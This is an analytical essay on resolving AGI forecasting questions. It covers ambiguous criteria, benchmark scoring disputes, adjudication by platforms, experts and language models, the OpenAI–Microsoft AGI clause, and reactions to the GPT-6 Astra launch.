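Both questions backdate the resolution to the first day on which the system "subsequently judged to satisfy the criteria" and its capabilities were publicly described. A talk, press release or paper is enough.

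Suppose a hobbyist shows in March 2027 that Astra can explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, and the adjudicators agree that it meets the other three conditions. The question should then resolve to early September 2026, when OpenAI released the model. Forecasters still predicting 2027 or later would learn that the milestone had occurred six months earlier. The NBER dates recessions this way, and it seems the right approach.

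But the wording also supports a date of March 2027, because it refers to the system "and its capabilities", and nobody had publicly described Astra's ability to play Montezuma's Revenge before the hobbyist did. The phrase "subsequently judged" favors the earlier date, because it implies that the verdict comes after the announcement, but a forecaster with points at stake could argue for either.

Under either reading, the date can be later than the day the ability first existed, because a company can keep a model private for months before telling the public. The rule uses the date of disclosure, which falls between the occurrence date and the recognition date. That is probably the best available choice for a public forecasting site, since outsiders can verify it, but finding out when the danger or the benefit began would require looking further back.

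### When the criteria give no answer

Some of these problems are specific to AGI, but many also arise in other subjects. Ordinary wording can turn out to be ambiguous even when the event is small and concrete. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly from cultured meat for less than $100. One candidate was a company's test kitchen, which at first gave its food away. It was unclear whether the kitchen counted as a restaurant, and whether it sold food at all, let alone regularly. The two had to appoint an arbiter, who remained uncertain even after ruling.

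Vague wording can make an AI forecast hard to score even when the same person writes and scores it. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. As AI proved more theorems, the forecaster decided that the prediction had failed, then found on closer inspection that the matter was more ambiguous. The forecaster could consult their own intentions, but that was not enough to clear up the wording.

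Criteria can also depend on an institution that doesn't last. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, offered a silver medal for a program that could pass as human in text conversation. It last ran in 2019, and no one had won that medal. Metaculus resolved its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as ambiguous. Only five people had forecast on it, so little was lost, but the weakly general question, with some 1,800 forecasters, refers to the same medal. That question remains usable because its wording, "of the type that would win" the prize, doesn't require the contest to exist. However, the contest's judges can no longer decide what would have won.

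### When the criteria give the wrong answer

A definite answer can be worse than none. In 2006 TradeSports, a betting exchange, offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a test missile that left its airspace by a certain date. The rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile. The exchange repeatedly asked the department for confirmation, but the department said that details about airspace were a matter of national security. TradeSports settled the contract as "no" and reminded traders that they were obliged to know the rules.

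TradeSports had good reason to rely on the Pentagon, which watches missile launches closely and would normally be the obvious source. If the exchange had ignored its rule afterward, traders who had studied it and bought "no" would have had a fair complaint. An adjudicator with more discretion could have followed the spirit of the contract, but traders would then have had to forecast the adjudicator's decision as well as the launch. Questions about AGI that rely on a company's confirmation have a similar weakness, because the company may refuse to confirm in order to protect its secrets.

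Often a test never takes place, even though no one has refused to run it. Imagine a forecaster in 2000 who predicts that by 2020 a program will reach superhuman strength at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, so the forecaster understood the technology well. But if no one built the Othello version by 2020, the prediction is false as written, because it also depended on researchers' interest in Othello.

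The obvious fix is to ask whether somebody could have built a qualifying system with the technology of 2020. That matches what the forecaster cared about, but a demonstration can no longer settle the question, so experts have to judge what would have happened. A trader on Manifold's weak AGI market asked whether it could resolve "yes" if nobody had tried the Loebner test but experts thought a model would pass. The creator replied that it could, if a majority of industry experts agreed and so did the creator. In the same reply, the creator expected weak AGI to arrive in time but was betting on "no", doubting that the experts would recognize it. The market had become a forecast of when experts would recognize weak AGI, and its price gave rather little information about when the technology would exist.

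Deciding whether a task is "feasible" requires judgment, and *Atari early* (Grace, 2020) works through an actual case. A 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers included a question on when AI would be able to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games, using no knowledge specific to each game. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. In 2020 DeepMind announced that its program Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set.

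Several questions remained. The human testers were professionals for at least 49 of the games, but they had practiced each for only about two hours, and higher scores by amateurs were easy to find online. Grace thought the program probably used no game-specific knowledge but admitted that the term was somewhat ambiguous. There are also hundreds of Atari games, so 57 are not "all Atari games".

The researchers who assembled the set had picked its 50 games at random from 123 suitable ones on a list of 381. A program that does well on a random sample will probably do well on the rest, so a good lab could likely finish the job within a year, which helped it meet the definition of feasible. Grace concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible already. The median respondent had given it a 10 percent chance by 2021 and a 50 percent chance by 2026, so it had come early, although only 19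 people had answered the version of the question that produced the 2021 figure.

If the criterion had been "done", the same evidence would have led to a "no", possibly a permanent one, since nobody has much reason to train a program on the remaining Atari games. "Feasible" is closer to the survey's purpose. But under that criterion, one careful person arrived at a probability after a good deal of argument, and a platform that has to pay out needs a more definite answer.

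### One model, two scores

Benchmarks seem firm because they produce a number, but that number can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organization behind the game-based benchmark ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for Astra. The model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which let it carry forward notes it had chosen to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations. The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

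The score from the standard harness makes it easier to compare companies' models under equal conditions, while the other score is closer to what a customer could get out of Astra. A question on whether AI had passed 90 percent would have resolved "yes" or "no" on the same day depending on which score the adjudicator used, and someone writing the question a year earlier could hardly have known to specify the harness.

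Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* had already run into a different problem when the benchmark's scoring rules became more generous after the market opened. In April 2026, the market's creator decided to use the new rules because the data needed to apply the old ones weren't public. Both of Astra's scores were above 50 percent, so the choice of harness didn't affect this market, though it would have if the threshold had been 70 percent.

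A score of 99.9 percent also leaves the test almost no room to measure further improvement. Forecasters who want to track progress then need a new benchmark, whose scores may not mean the same thing. A high score may not even bear on AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims, was impressed by the model but warned that success on ARC-AGI does not prove AGI, despite the test's name. He expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, which no score on a set of puzzle games could rule out.

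### Gold at the Olympiad

Some AI milestones resolve with little dispute and almost no recognition lag. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which the world's best school students attempt six problems worth seven points each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. Informed observers accepted this within days.

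The organizers of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) had done most of the work that AGI forecasters have to do for themselves. They wrote new problems, so no model could have trained on them, and set the gold threshold from the students' results, under rules that long predated the dispute about AI. The date was set in advance, and the companies were eager to take part, unlike with Montezuma's Revenge. The one weakness was the grading, because IMO coordinators graded Google's answers while OpenAI relied on former medalists it had recruited.

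Even so, traders had argued beforehand about what would count. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* grew out of a disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers known for their work on AI risk. One trader thought a new model should count if it took the most recent past paper without having seen the questions, as a Metaculus question on the 2025 informatics olympiad allowed. The trader conceded that a strict reading of the market's requirement that the system be built "before the IMO" would rule this out. Others asked whether the winning model had to be open source. In the end, the argument about past papers did not matter, because a winning model already existed when the contest began. An open-source condition would still have mattered, because neither company had released its model for others to run.

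The sharpest difference was between two of Christiano's own forecasts. In 2021 he gave a 4 percent chance that an AI built before one of the next few contests would solve that contest's hardest problem, normally number six, and about an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold. In 2025 both companies' models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, so that year's results met the condition for gold but not the one for the hardest problem, even though the two sound like the same achievement.

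The 2025 exam was also unusual. An IMO generally has two easy problems, two medium ones and two hard ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, to show in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the 2025 exam had only one hard problem. A model could therefore win gold without solving a hard problem, and Epoch AI concluded that the result revealed little about how far the models had advanced. With a second hard problem, the same two models might well have won silver.

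## Who decides when an outcome is disputed?

The Olympiad had official coordinators and a gold threshold that nobody in AI had chosen. Most AI milestones have neither, so somebody has to read the criteria, look at the evidence and decide. The recession committee can do this because economists have deferred to it for decades. Forecasting sites lack that standing, and they have given the job to people ranging from their own staff to anyone who holds a particular cryptocurrency.

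### Platform staff

On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question. Question writers may not reserve that power for themselves or give it to other users. Metaculus also rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it considers them important enough. An AGI question would need that exemption, because checking whether a two-hour Turing test was difficult enough for the machine would take longer than 15 minutes even if the organizers published every transcript.

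Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Staff therefore follow the written text when a reasonable reading gives an answer, and otherwise resolve the question as ambiguous or annul it. This happened to a Metaculus question about AI matching human skill at forecasting, *When will an AI program be better than humans*, and none of its 185 forecasters got a score.

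A forecaster who finds a flaw in an open question can alert the staff, who may clarify the question if that doesn't change its meaning much. After the question closes, the forecaster needs stronger evidence. Staff do sometimes reverse a resolution they got wrong, but the same organization that made the ruling hears the appeal.

For questions that it expects to rank in the top 1 percent by impact, Metaculus uses a Resolution Council of one or more people, named in the resolution criteria, who have authority to choose the best-fitting answer. The aim is for fewer important questions to resolve as ambiguous. This makes forecasters more likely to get a score, but they have to guess how the council's members will think. Metaculus may also replace a member who is unavailable, and it will quite likely need to on a question that stays open into the 2030s.

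### The question's author

On Manifold, the person who creates a market usually resolves it. This is quick, and the creator knows what the question was supposed to mean. But creators can also trade in their own markets, as the creator of the weak AGI market did while keeping the final decision. The creator conceded that the market's test, agreement by "the majority of industry experts", was vague and promised to use common sense. The creator was open about the bet, and nothing suggests bad faith, but other traders had only the creator's word to rely on.

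Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* handled this better, because its author promised not to trade. If nobody published a decisive result, the author would resolve the market to their own percentage confidence that one engineer with four months could have made an existing AI system good enough. This allows the market to resolve even if nobody runs the test, though traders are then betting on how confident one person will be.

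One trader on Manifold refused to bet on the weak AGI market under its expert clause, arguing that people in the industry are biased toward the products they sell, and compared the rule to asking car salesmen how good the car is. The trader wanted a test that a machine either passes or fails, such as the Turing test. Another replied that there are many Turing tests, that ChatGPT had already passed some of them, and that language models were doing surprisingly well on tests while struggling in actual use.

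The objection about bias is strong against employees of AI companies and weaker against independent academics, but the market's terms did not distinguish between them. Disagreement among experts may be a bigger difficulty than bias. Norvig and Bach disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so the choice of experts can decide the answer even if neither is biased.

### Experts on call

If people dispute whether a system qualifies under either of Metaculus's two AGI questions, the question's author and two AI experts, whom the author chooses in good faith, decide by majority vote. The experts can contribute knowledge that the site's staff may lack. But the author still has a good deal of power, because they pick the other two members and need only one of them to agree. Forecasters don't yet know who the experts will be. The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Metaculus's own guideline that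 authors should not have authority over resolution.

In 2019, Lagerros and Goldhaber, who ran a small company called Parallel, tried to set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel that any forecasting project could use. It was meant for questions that staff could not settle by looking something up, such as whether someone could have built a certain Othello program, even though nobody had. The council would also compare results across two benchmarks after researchers had moved from one to the other, decide what counts as "hard-coded domain knowledge", and judge how plausible a line of research looked.

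The organizers of the AI Forecasting Resolution Council planned for at least five members with technical training in AI, and perhaps 20 later, from a range of organizations and research fields. Members would meet about once a quarter to vote on a batch of questions, settling yes-or-no cases by majority. Each would publicly pledge to answer by a set date, in return for a symbolic payment. In Parallel's *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request*, a form for submitting cases, the organizers promised to reply within a week on whether the council could take the case. They also meant to add the council's verdicts to an open dictionary of AI terms, so that later questions could build on them.

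Precedents would have made the council more predictable over time. But members did not have to justify their votes, and it is hard to apply a precedent to a new case without knowing the reasons for it.

The council began as a trial and seems to have lapsed without producing a verdict that later forecasters relied on. In 2023, a group writing AI questions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy made many of them depend on a "resolution council" that someone would still have to recruit. Timing was probably part of the difficulty, since the first members were to serve for about a year and many of the AI questions that most need expert judgment take much longer to resolve.

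### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, runs Long Bets, a registry of public wagers in which the winnings go to charity. Under its rules, a bet is over if both bettors are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise, the foundation decides. Bets run for at least two years, and there are no partial wins.

In the registry's first wager, *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, thinks none will, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks one will. They knew Alan Turing had left most details of the test open, including how long the conversation should last. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out general rules and leaves the rest to a committee of three.

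Each bettor takes a seat on the committee or names someone to fill it, and those two members choose a third person with a middle position. If they can't agree, the foundation picks the third member. If a bettor is no longer available, the foundation appoints someone to represent his views, based on the essay he wrote about the bet. Because the bias on each side is known, the committee may be easier to trust than a panel of experts who all claim to have none.

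The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", who must be strangers to the judges. Each judge spends two hours chatting by text with each foil and with the computer. Each trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews, and a full session has at least three trials, or 72 hours. By comparison, the conversations in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human than Real Humans* lasted 5 or 15 minutes.

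To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. It must also do well when each judge ranks all four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). Its median rank has to equal or beat the median of at least two foils. In this invented example, it does:

| Candidate | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
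| Foil 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Foil 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Foil 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The ranking makes the test harder, because a computer could fool all three judges and still fail if each judge found the real people slightly more convincing.

Even these rules have gaps. They require three trials without specifying how many the computer has to pass. They also define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, "whether used externally" or implanted. The rules date from 2002, and on a strict reading this definition might now exclude a judge who does all their work with an AI assistant. The bettors can amend the rules, as can the committee if a bettor is unavailable, but only if the rules prove inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's intent.

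The bet's best feature is that somebody is committed to running the test. Kurzweil or a committee member can call for an early session by paying for it, and the foundation plans a final one in 2029. If no computer has passed by the end of that year, Kapor wins. This avoids the problem with the Montezuma's Revenge question, where the answer depends on whether anyone bothers to run the test.

Other forecasts now depend on the committee's work. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and they gave Kurzweil's side an 85 percent chance in October 2025. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60 percent in July 2025 and will resolve based only on the foundation's announcement, regardless of other Turing tests.

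### Votes by token holders

Polymarket leaves disputed outcomes to people who own a cryptocurrency called UMA. They lock up their tokens and vote, and those on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets from the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why this might produce honest answers. Voters want to be in the majority, so they have to guess how strangers will vote, and the truth is usually the most obvious guess. They also have a reason to protect trust in the rulings, because the token would lose value without it.

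The system's weakness is that it rewards voters for agreeing with each other, and only indirectly for being right. Voters may also have bet on the outcome they are judging, and those with more tokens have more influence.

The best-known dispute was over whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had worn a suit. He had vowed not to wear one until the war ended, and Polymarket traders bet on whether he would. At the Pope's funeral in 2025 he wore a dark jacket that most news organizations did not call a suit, and the voters ruled that it was not one. He then wore an outfit to a NATO summit that the BBC and others did call a suit. The market first resolved yes, but token holders disputed that, the vote swung back and forth, and the final ruling was no. *Mantic Monday* puts the betting at over $100 million, and a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets* puts it at over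 $200 million.

Losing traders complained that large token holders had been judging their own bets, but the ruling was defensible. A well-known menswear commentator thought the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one. People disagreed even though they could all see the outfit, so they will probably also disagree about whether an AI system counts as AGI.

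The system came closer to failing outright in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. Voters had already decided that an apparent agreement in February 2025 didn't count. In March, traders holding "yes" waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then pushed for a "yes" based on the same February agreement. With two minutes left, an employee announced that the company favored "no". Voters nearly always follow such advice, but this time it came too late for them to switch. Polymarket then changed its recommendation to "yes", and the final vote was 99 percent "yes", a margin that would normally suggest the case was easy to decide.

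A contract can also create a dispute by allowing two sources that may disagree. More than $6 million was traded on Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, in which the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The adjudicators had to choose between official information and a consensus of credible reporting. Traders called the process rigged and described it as "judge, jury, and executioner".

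### An exchange's own officials

Kalshi, a US exchange, has a staff member decide whether events met the criteria. This avoids crowds and voting deadlines, but traders still disagree with the results. A contract on the size of the 2025 Oscars audience was to settle when a major news source published the figure. *The New York Times* published one a few minutes after the ceremony, without calling it preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first figure, so traders who had correctly forecast the size of the audience lost money to those whose forecasts matched the early estimate.

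A rule that names one source gives much of the decision to whoever runs that source. On November 12, 2025, President Trump signed a bill ending a government shutdown, but a contract on the end date depended on a federal agency's website, which didn't show the change until the 13th. Traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost because of the one-day lag in recognition. In another case, somebody at the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank whose maps Polymarket was using, altered a map hours before a market resolved so that it showed Russia holding a Ukrainian town. Polymarket paid out on the false map, and the institute later fired a staff member. A contract that relied on one AI leaderboard would be open to similar tampering.

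### Language models as judges

Careful human adjudication is slow. In the a16z crypto article, published by a venture firm that invests in cryptocurrency, Stanford political economist Andrew Hall argues for using AI instead. Whoever creates a contract would choose a specific version of a language model and the exact prompt, and record both on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. Traders could inspect both before betting. The model holds no tokens and can't be bribed. It will make mistakes, but Hall thinks traders can allow for them as long as the mistakes are predictable.

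Hall accepts that an attacker could still plant false stories where the model will look for evidence. Freezing the model may make this easier in one way, since the attacker can test fake articles on an identical copy until one works. For AI milestones, a contract written in 2026 might also need its judge in 2035, long after the developer has withdrawn that version. And the judge of whether OpenAI had built AGI might not be neutral, since it would be a model from OpenAI or one of its competitors.

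Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, measured how well an automated system for resolving forecasting questions works. They had AI agents write 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, and resolved them in January 2026. Three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro each searched the web and gave an answer, and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was the tiebreaker for the 131 questions where they disagreed.

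An expert forecaster then checked 100 randomly chosen questions and found four errors, two of them wrong answers and two of them questions the system should have annulled. The estimated error rate is 4.9 percent, slightly above four in 100 because the calculation starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 1.6 to 9.8 percent. The human checks took 13 minutes per question on average, close to the limit Metaculus sets for its staff.

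The annulments matter more for AGI than the overall rate. On their own, the Gemini agents would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. A judge with this habit will give a firm yes or no on a question that has no good answer. The test questions were also easier for the agents, because Bosse and colleagues kept only about one question in nine and required another agent to be very certain that a computer could resolve it. Both Metaculus AGI questions would probably have failed this filter.

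A second 2026 experiment gave three less capable models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, the same search results for 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. Combining their votes, with more weight for confident answers, gave the right result 83.4 percent of the time, only one percentage point better than the best model alone. When the models debated first, accuracy fell to about 76 percent because confident wrong answers led other models to switch from correct ones.

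When all three models gave the same answer with high confidence, though, they were right 97.9 percent of the time. These cases made up 47 percent of the questions, which implies an accuracy of about 71 percent on the rest. A platform could let models settle the cases where they confidently agree and send the others to people. Today's models would surely do better on both tests, but a disputed AGI question would still almost certainly go to people.

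### Letter and spirit

A question's wording sometimes supports a different resolution than its purpose does. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, platforms usually either invalidate an ambiguous question or appoint an arbiter, whose decision may be hard to predict. David Manheim, a forecaster and policy researcher, wanted clearer principles for such cases.

In *Systematizing Epistemics*, Manheim compares forecasting with accounting. American accounting relies mostly on detailed rules, and companies look for gaps in them. International accounting relies more on general principles, such as honesty and consistency, which leave fewer gaps but require more trust in accountants. Forecasters face a similar choice and usually prefer strict rules because they want to know what will earn a good score. But readers want an answer to the question they had in mind. A question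 about how many people caught COVID-19 in early 2020, for example, could end up measuring how quickly governments rolled out tests.

Manheim would assume by default that a question is about the world rather than what a source reports. If a named source stops publishing and recommends a successor, the adjudicator should use the successor. Metaculus similarly replaces a defunct source with an equivalent unless the question rules that out.

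A commenter replied that most of Manheim's principles still amount to following rules, since they involve precise criteria and little ambiguity. The only real change would be to follow the spirit of a question when it conflicts with the letter, and the commenter thought that uncertainty about rulings would do more harm than an occasional wrong ruling. They had become much less comfortable using Polymarket after it, in their opinion, changed the criteria of a US election market.

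Manheim gave a narrower answer than the original post, saying that intent should affect the result only when the wording is ambiguous, by deciding between the possible readings. The commenter was still not satisfied, because people disagree about what is clear. One question had confused another forecaster even though it had seemed completely unambiguous to the commenter and to the question's author.

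A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that Kurzweil should lose his bet with Kapor by the letter of its terms, because nobody will train an AI to lie as thoroughly as the test requires. The trader also recalled a suggestion that Kapor would break the spirit of the bet if he claimed victory on the grounds that the machine was obviously smarter than a person. Under Manheim's rule, Kapor should still win, since the pass conditions are clear and a machine that the judges can identify has failed. But the bet's own rules allow changes that serve Turing's intent, so Kurzweil could use them to appeal to the spirit of the bet, or Kapor could concede.

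Manheim's narrower version seems the best available rule for adjudicators. It protects people who read the terms carefully and gives some guidance when the terms don't cover what happened. But someone still has to decide whether the wording is clear, and on an AGI question that may be the whole dispute. Adjudicators differ considerably in how well equipped they are to decide that.

| Adjudicator | Expertise in AI | Independence | Speed | Predictability | Appeal |
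|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus staff | Mostly general | Fairly high | Fast on simple questions | High when the text is clear | Staff can reverse their own errors |
| Question's author (Manifold) | Varies | Low if the author trades | Fast | Depends on the author | Moderators step in on some markets |
| Author plus two experts (Metaculus AGI questions) | High | Depends on whom the author picks | Slow, since the author must first recruit them | Low until forecasters know the names | Metaculus can still correct an error |
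| Resolution Council of 2019 | High | Fairly high, with members from several organizations | About once a quarter | Low at first, better with precedents | Hard, because members need not give reasons |
| Kurzweil and Kapor committee | Depends on the members | Balanced by design | At least 72 hours of interviews per session | Fairly high, with some gaps | The bettors can agree on a winner themselves |
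| UMA token holders (Polymarket) | None required | Low if voters hold bets | Fast, with a voting deadline | Fair in easy cases, poor in close ones | The vote is itself the appeal |
| Kalshi staff | Mostly general | The exchange judges its own contracts | Fast | High for those who read the terms literally | Kalshi stood by its Oscars ruling |
| Language models | Broad but unreliable | No bets, but an AI company built the judge | Fastest | High if the model and prompt are fixed | People can review split decisions |

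## What happens when a company's own announcement is the test?

An adjudicator has less to work out when a question is only about whether a company has announced AGI. Nobody has to run a Turing test or recruit experts, and the announcement comes with a date. Several prediction markets use this test. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, also depended on OpenAI declaring AGI, until the two companies dropped that condition in April 2026.

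### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power and planned to raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through OpenAI's web pages.

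OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to the company's website, its nonprofit board would decide when OpenAI had built such a system. OpenAI could therefore end the other party's rights by deciding that its own product was AGI, under a definition that doesn't specify which work counts or how to measure it. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine joked that OpenAI might one day send its investors a final check and say goodbye, and that they would have no legal recourse.

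In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a financial test for AGI. According to documents OpenAI had given investors, the company would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The companies had not published the agreement, so this figure depends on press reporting. OpenAI's own announcements confirm what later happened to the clause.

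The reported test concerned the ability to generate profits, which is harder to check than a profit figure because a company might claim it years before earning the money. The test also doesn't measure general intelligence. A narrow product could earn $100 billion if enough people bought it, and a system that could do most jobs might earn little if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. The test made more sense as protection for Microsoft, because OpenAI could no longer end the deal before its investors could at least expect their returns.

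### The panel of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 the companies replaced this arrangement. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify the declaration. Several of Microsoft's rights depended on the result.

| Part of the deal | What AGI would have changed | Who would have gained |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods | It would have ended on verification instead of running through 2030 | OpenAI |
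| OpenAI's agreement to share revenue with Microsoft | It would have ended on verification | OpenAI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights, including those of its cloud service, Azure | They would have ended | OpenAI |
| Limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to build AGI with OpenAI's technology | They would have ended once OpenAI declared AGI | Microsoft |
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Nothing, since it ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI | Neither |

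OpenAI's summary distinguishes between declaring AGI and verifying it. The limits on Microsoft's computing power applied only until AGI was declared, while the revenue sharing continued until the panel confirmed it. If the panel had taken a year to decide, Microsoft would have been free of the limits for that year and would still have received its share of the revenue.

OpenAI had a financial incentive to declare AGI early, while Microsoft would have benefited from a late verdict. But Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, so its stake would have gained perhaps 27 cents for every dollar that OpenAI stopped sharing with it. OpenAI also had reason to be cautious, because a panel that rejected its declaration would have embarrassed it in public.

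The panel was a reasonable protection against a false alarm but not against a miss, because it had nothing to verify until OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, perhaps to avoid attention from regulators, the panel would have had no role.

When OpenAI announced the panel, it did not name any members or explain how the companies would choose them. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same. They dropped the trigger on 27 April. They apparently never publicly named a panel.

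Under the April terms, which Willison quotes, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its license through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Willison took the wording to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

The two companies knew more about OpenAI's systems than any forecasting site could, and they could afford good lawyers, yet they settled on calendar dates and a cap. This is fairly strong evidence that the people with the most money at stake did not want to depend on an AGI trigger. It doesn't show that nobody can write a workable one, because the companies may have had other reasons to renegotiate.

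### "Welcome to the AGI era"

Brockman briefed reporters on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a little over four months after the clause ended. He came close to declaring AGI several times. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as expecting later observers to date AGI's arrival to "about this time". *Reaching AGI* (Reece, 2026) reports that he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualified, then added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

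When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman didn't answer yes or no. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the account Siegler quotes. OpenAI did apply a different formal label that same week, classing Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety rules (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

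OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more critical of the term AGI. On a podcast shortly before, he had called it very poorly defined at best and said he had been tempted to call it an irrelevant marketing term, according to the Chinese news report *黄仁勋回应OpenAI发布Astra* (凤凰网, 2026).

On 6 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that it was his second such declaration of the year. In March he had based the claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. On an earnings call in August, he had called AGI a senseless milestone and said that it had already arrived for certain tasks. Someone using Huang's statements to date AGI would have to choose between March and September.

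Both men had a commercial interest in what they said, though that doesn't make their claims false. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and Huang mentioned that 400,000 more would soon come online. OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares on the stock market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* gives the planned listing as context for the phrase "AGI era", but adds that Brockman may well be right. A year earlier, the same remarks could have started a dispute with Microsoft about whether OpenAI had declared AGI. The clause behind that risk had ended by September 2026, so OpenAI's executives could talk about AGI with less risk, regardless of what Astra could do.

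### Astra and the proposed tests

The AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra with proposed tests because neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The tests range from Turing's original imitation game to the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the imitation game, the comparison relies on evidence from earlier GPT models instead of a result for Astra.

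The available scores for Astra are uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam. Without scores for human workers on the same tasks, these figures can't show whether Astra outperforms people at most valuable work.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which measures how well AI does economically valuable work, comes closer to the company's own definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of the launch materials. Astra may still have done well on it, but GDPval would have been the obvious place to start if OpenAI had wanted to argue that Astra met the Charter's definition.

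The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's stronger model found the Navier–Stokes solution, and Astra only formalized and verified it. An adjudicator therefore can't count the discovery as evidence that Astra is AGI, but perhaps can if the question is whether OpenAI has built AGI. The company's statements in September, however, were mostly about Astra.

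ARC Prize warned, as Marcus had, that a top score on ARC-AGI-3 is not in itself proof of AGI. It built the benchmark to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills, which is only part of what most people mean by general intelligence. OpenAI put the higher of the model's two scores near the top of its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

Gary Marcus answered Huang by pointing to a test that he and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, had proposed before Astra existed. The test has ten very different tasks, and the two agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence that a system is general. Somebody still has to run the tasks and judge the results, but the test has one advantage over the Metaculus questions, which require a system to meet every condition. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each task, it would pass at least eight about 93 percent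 of the time, but all ten only 35 percent of the time. A single neglected task, like the Atari game in the weakly general question, could not delay the verdict.

### Betting on the announcement

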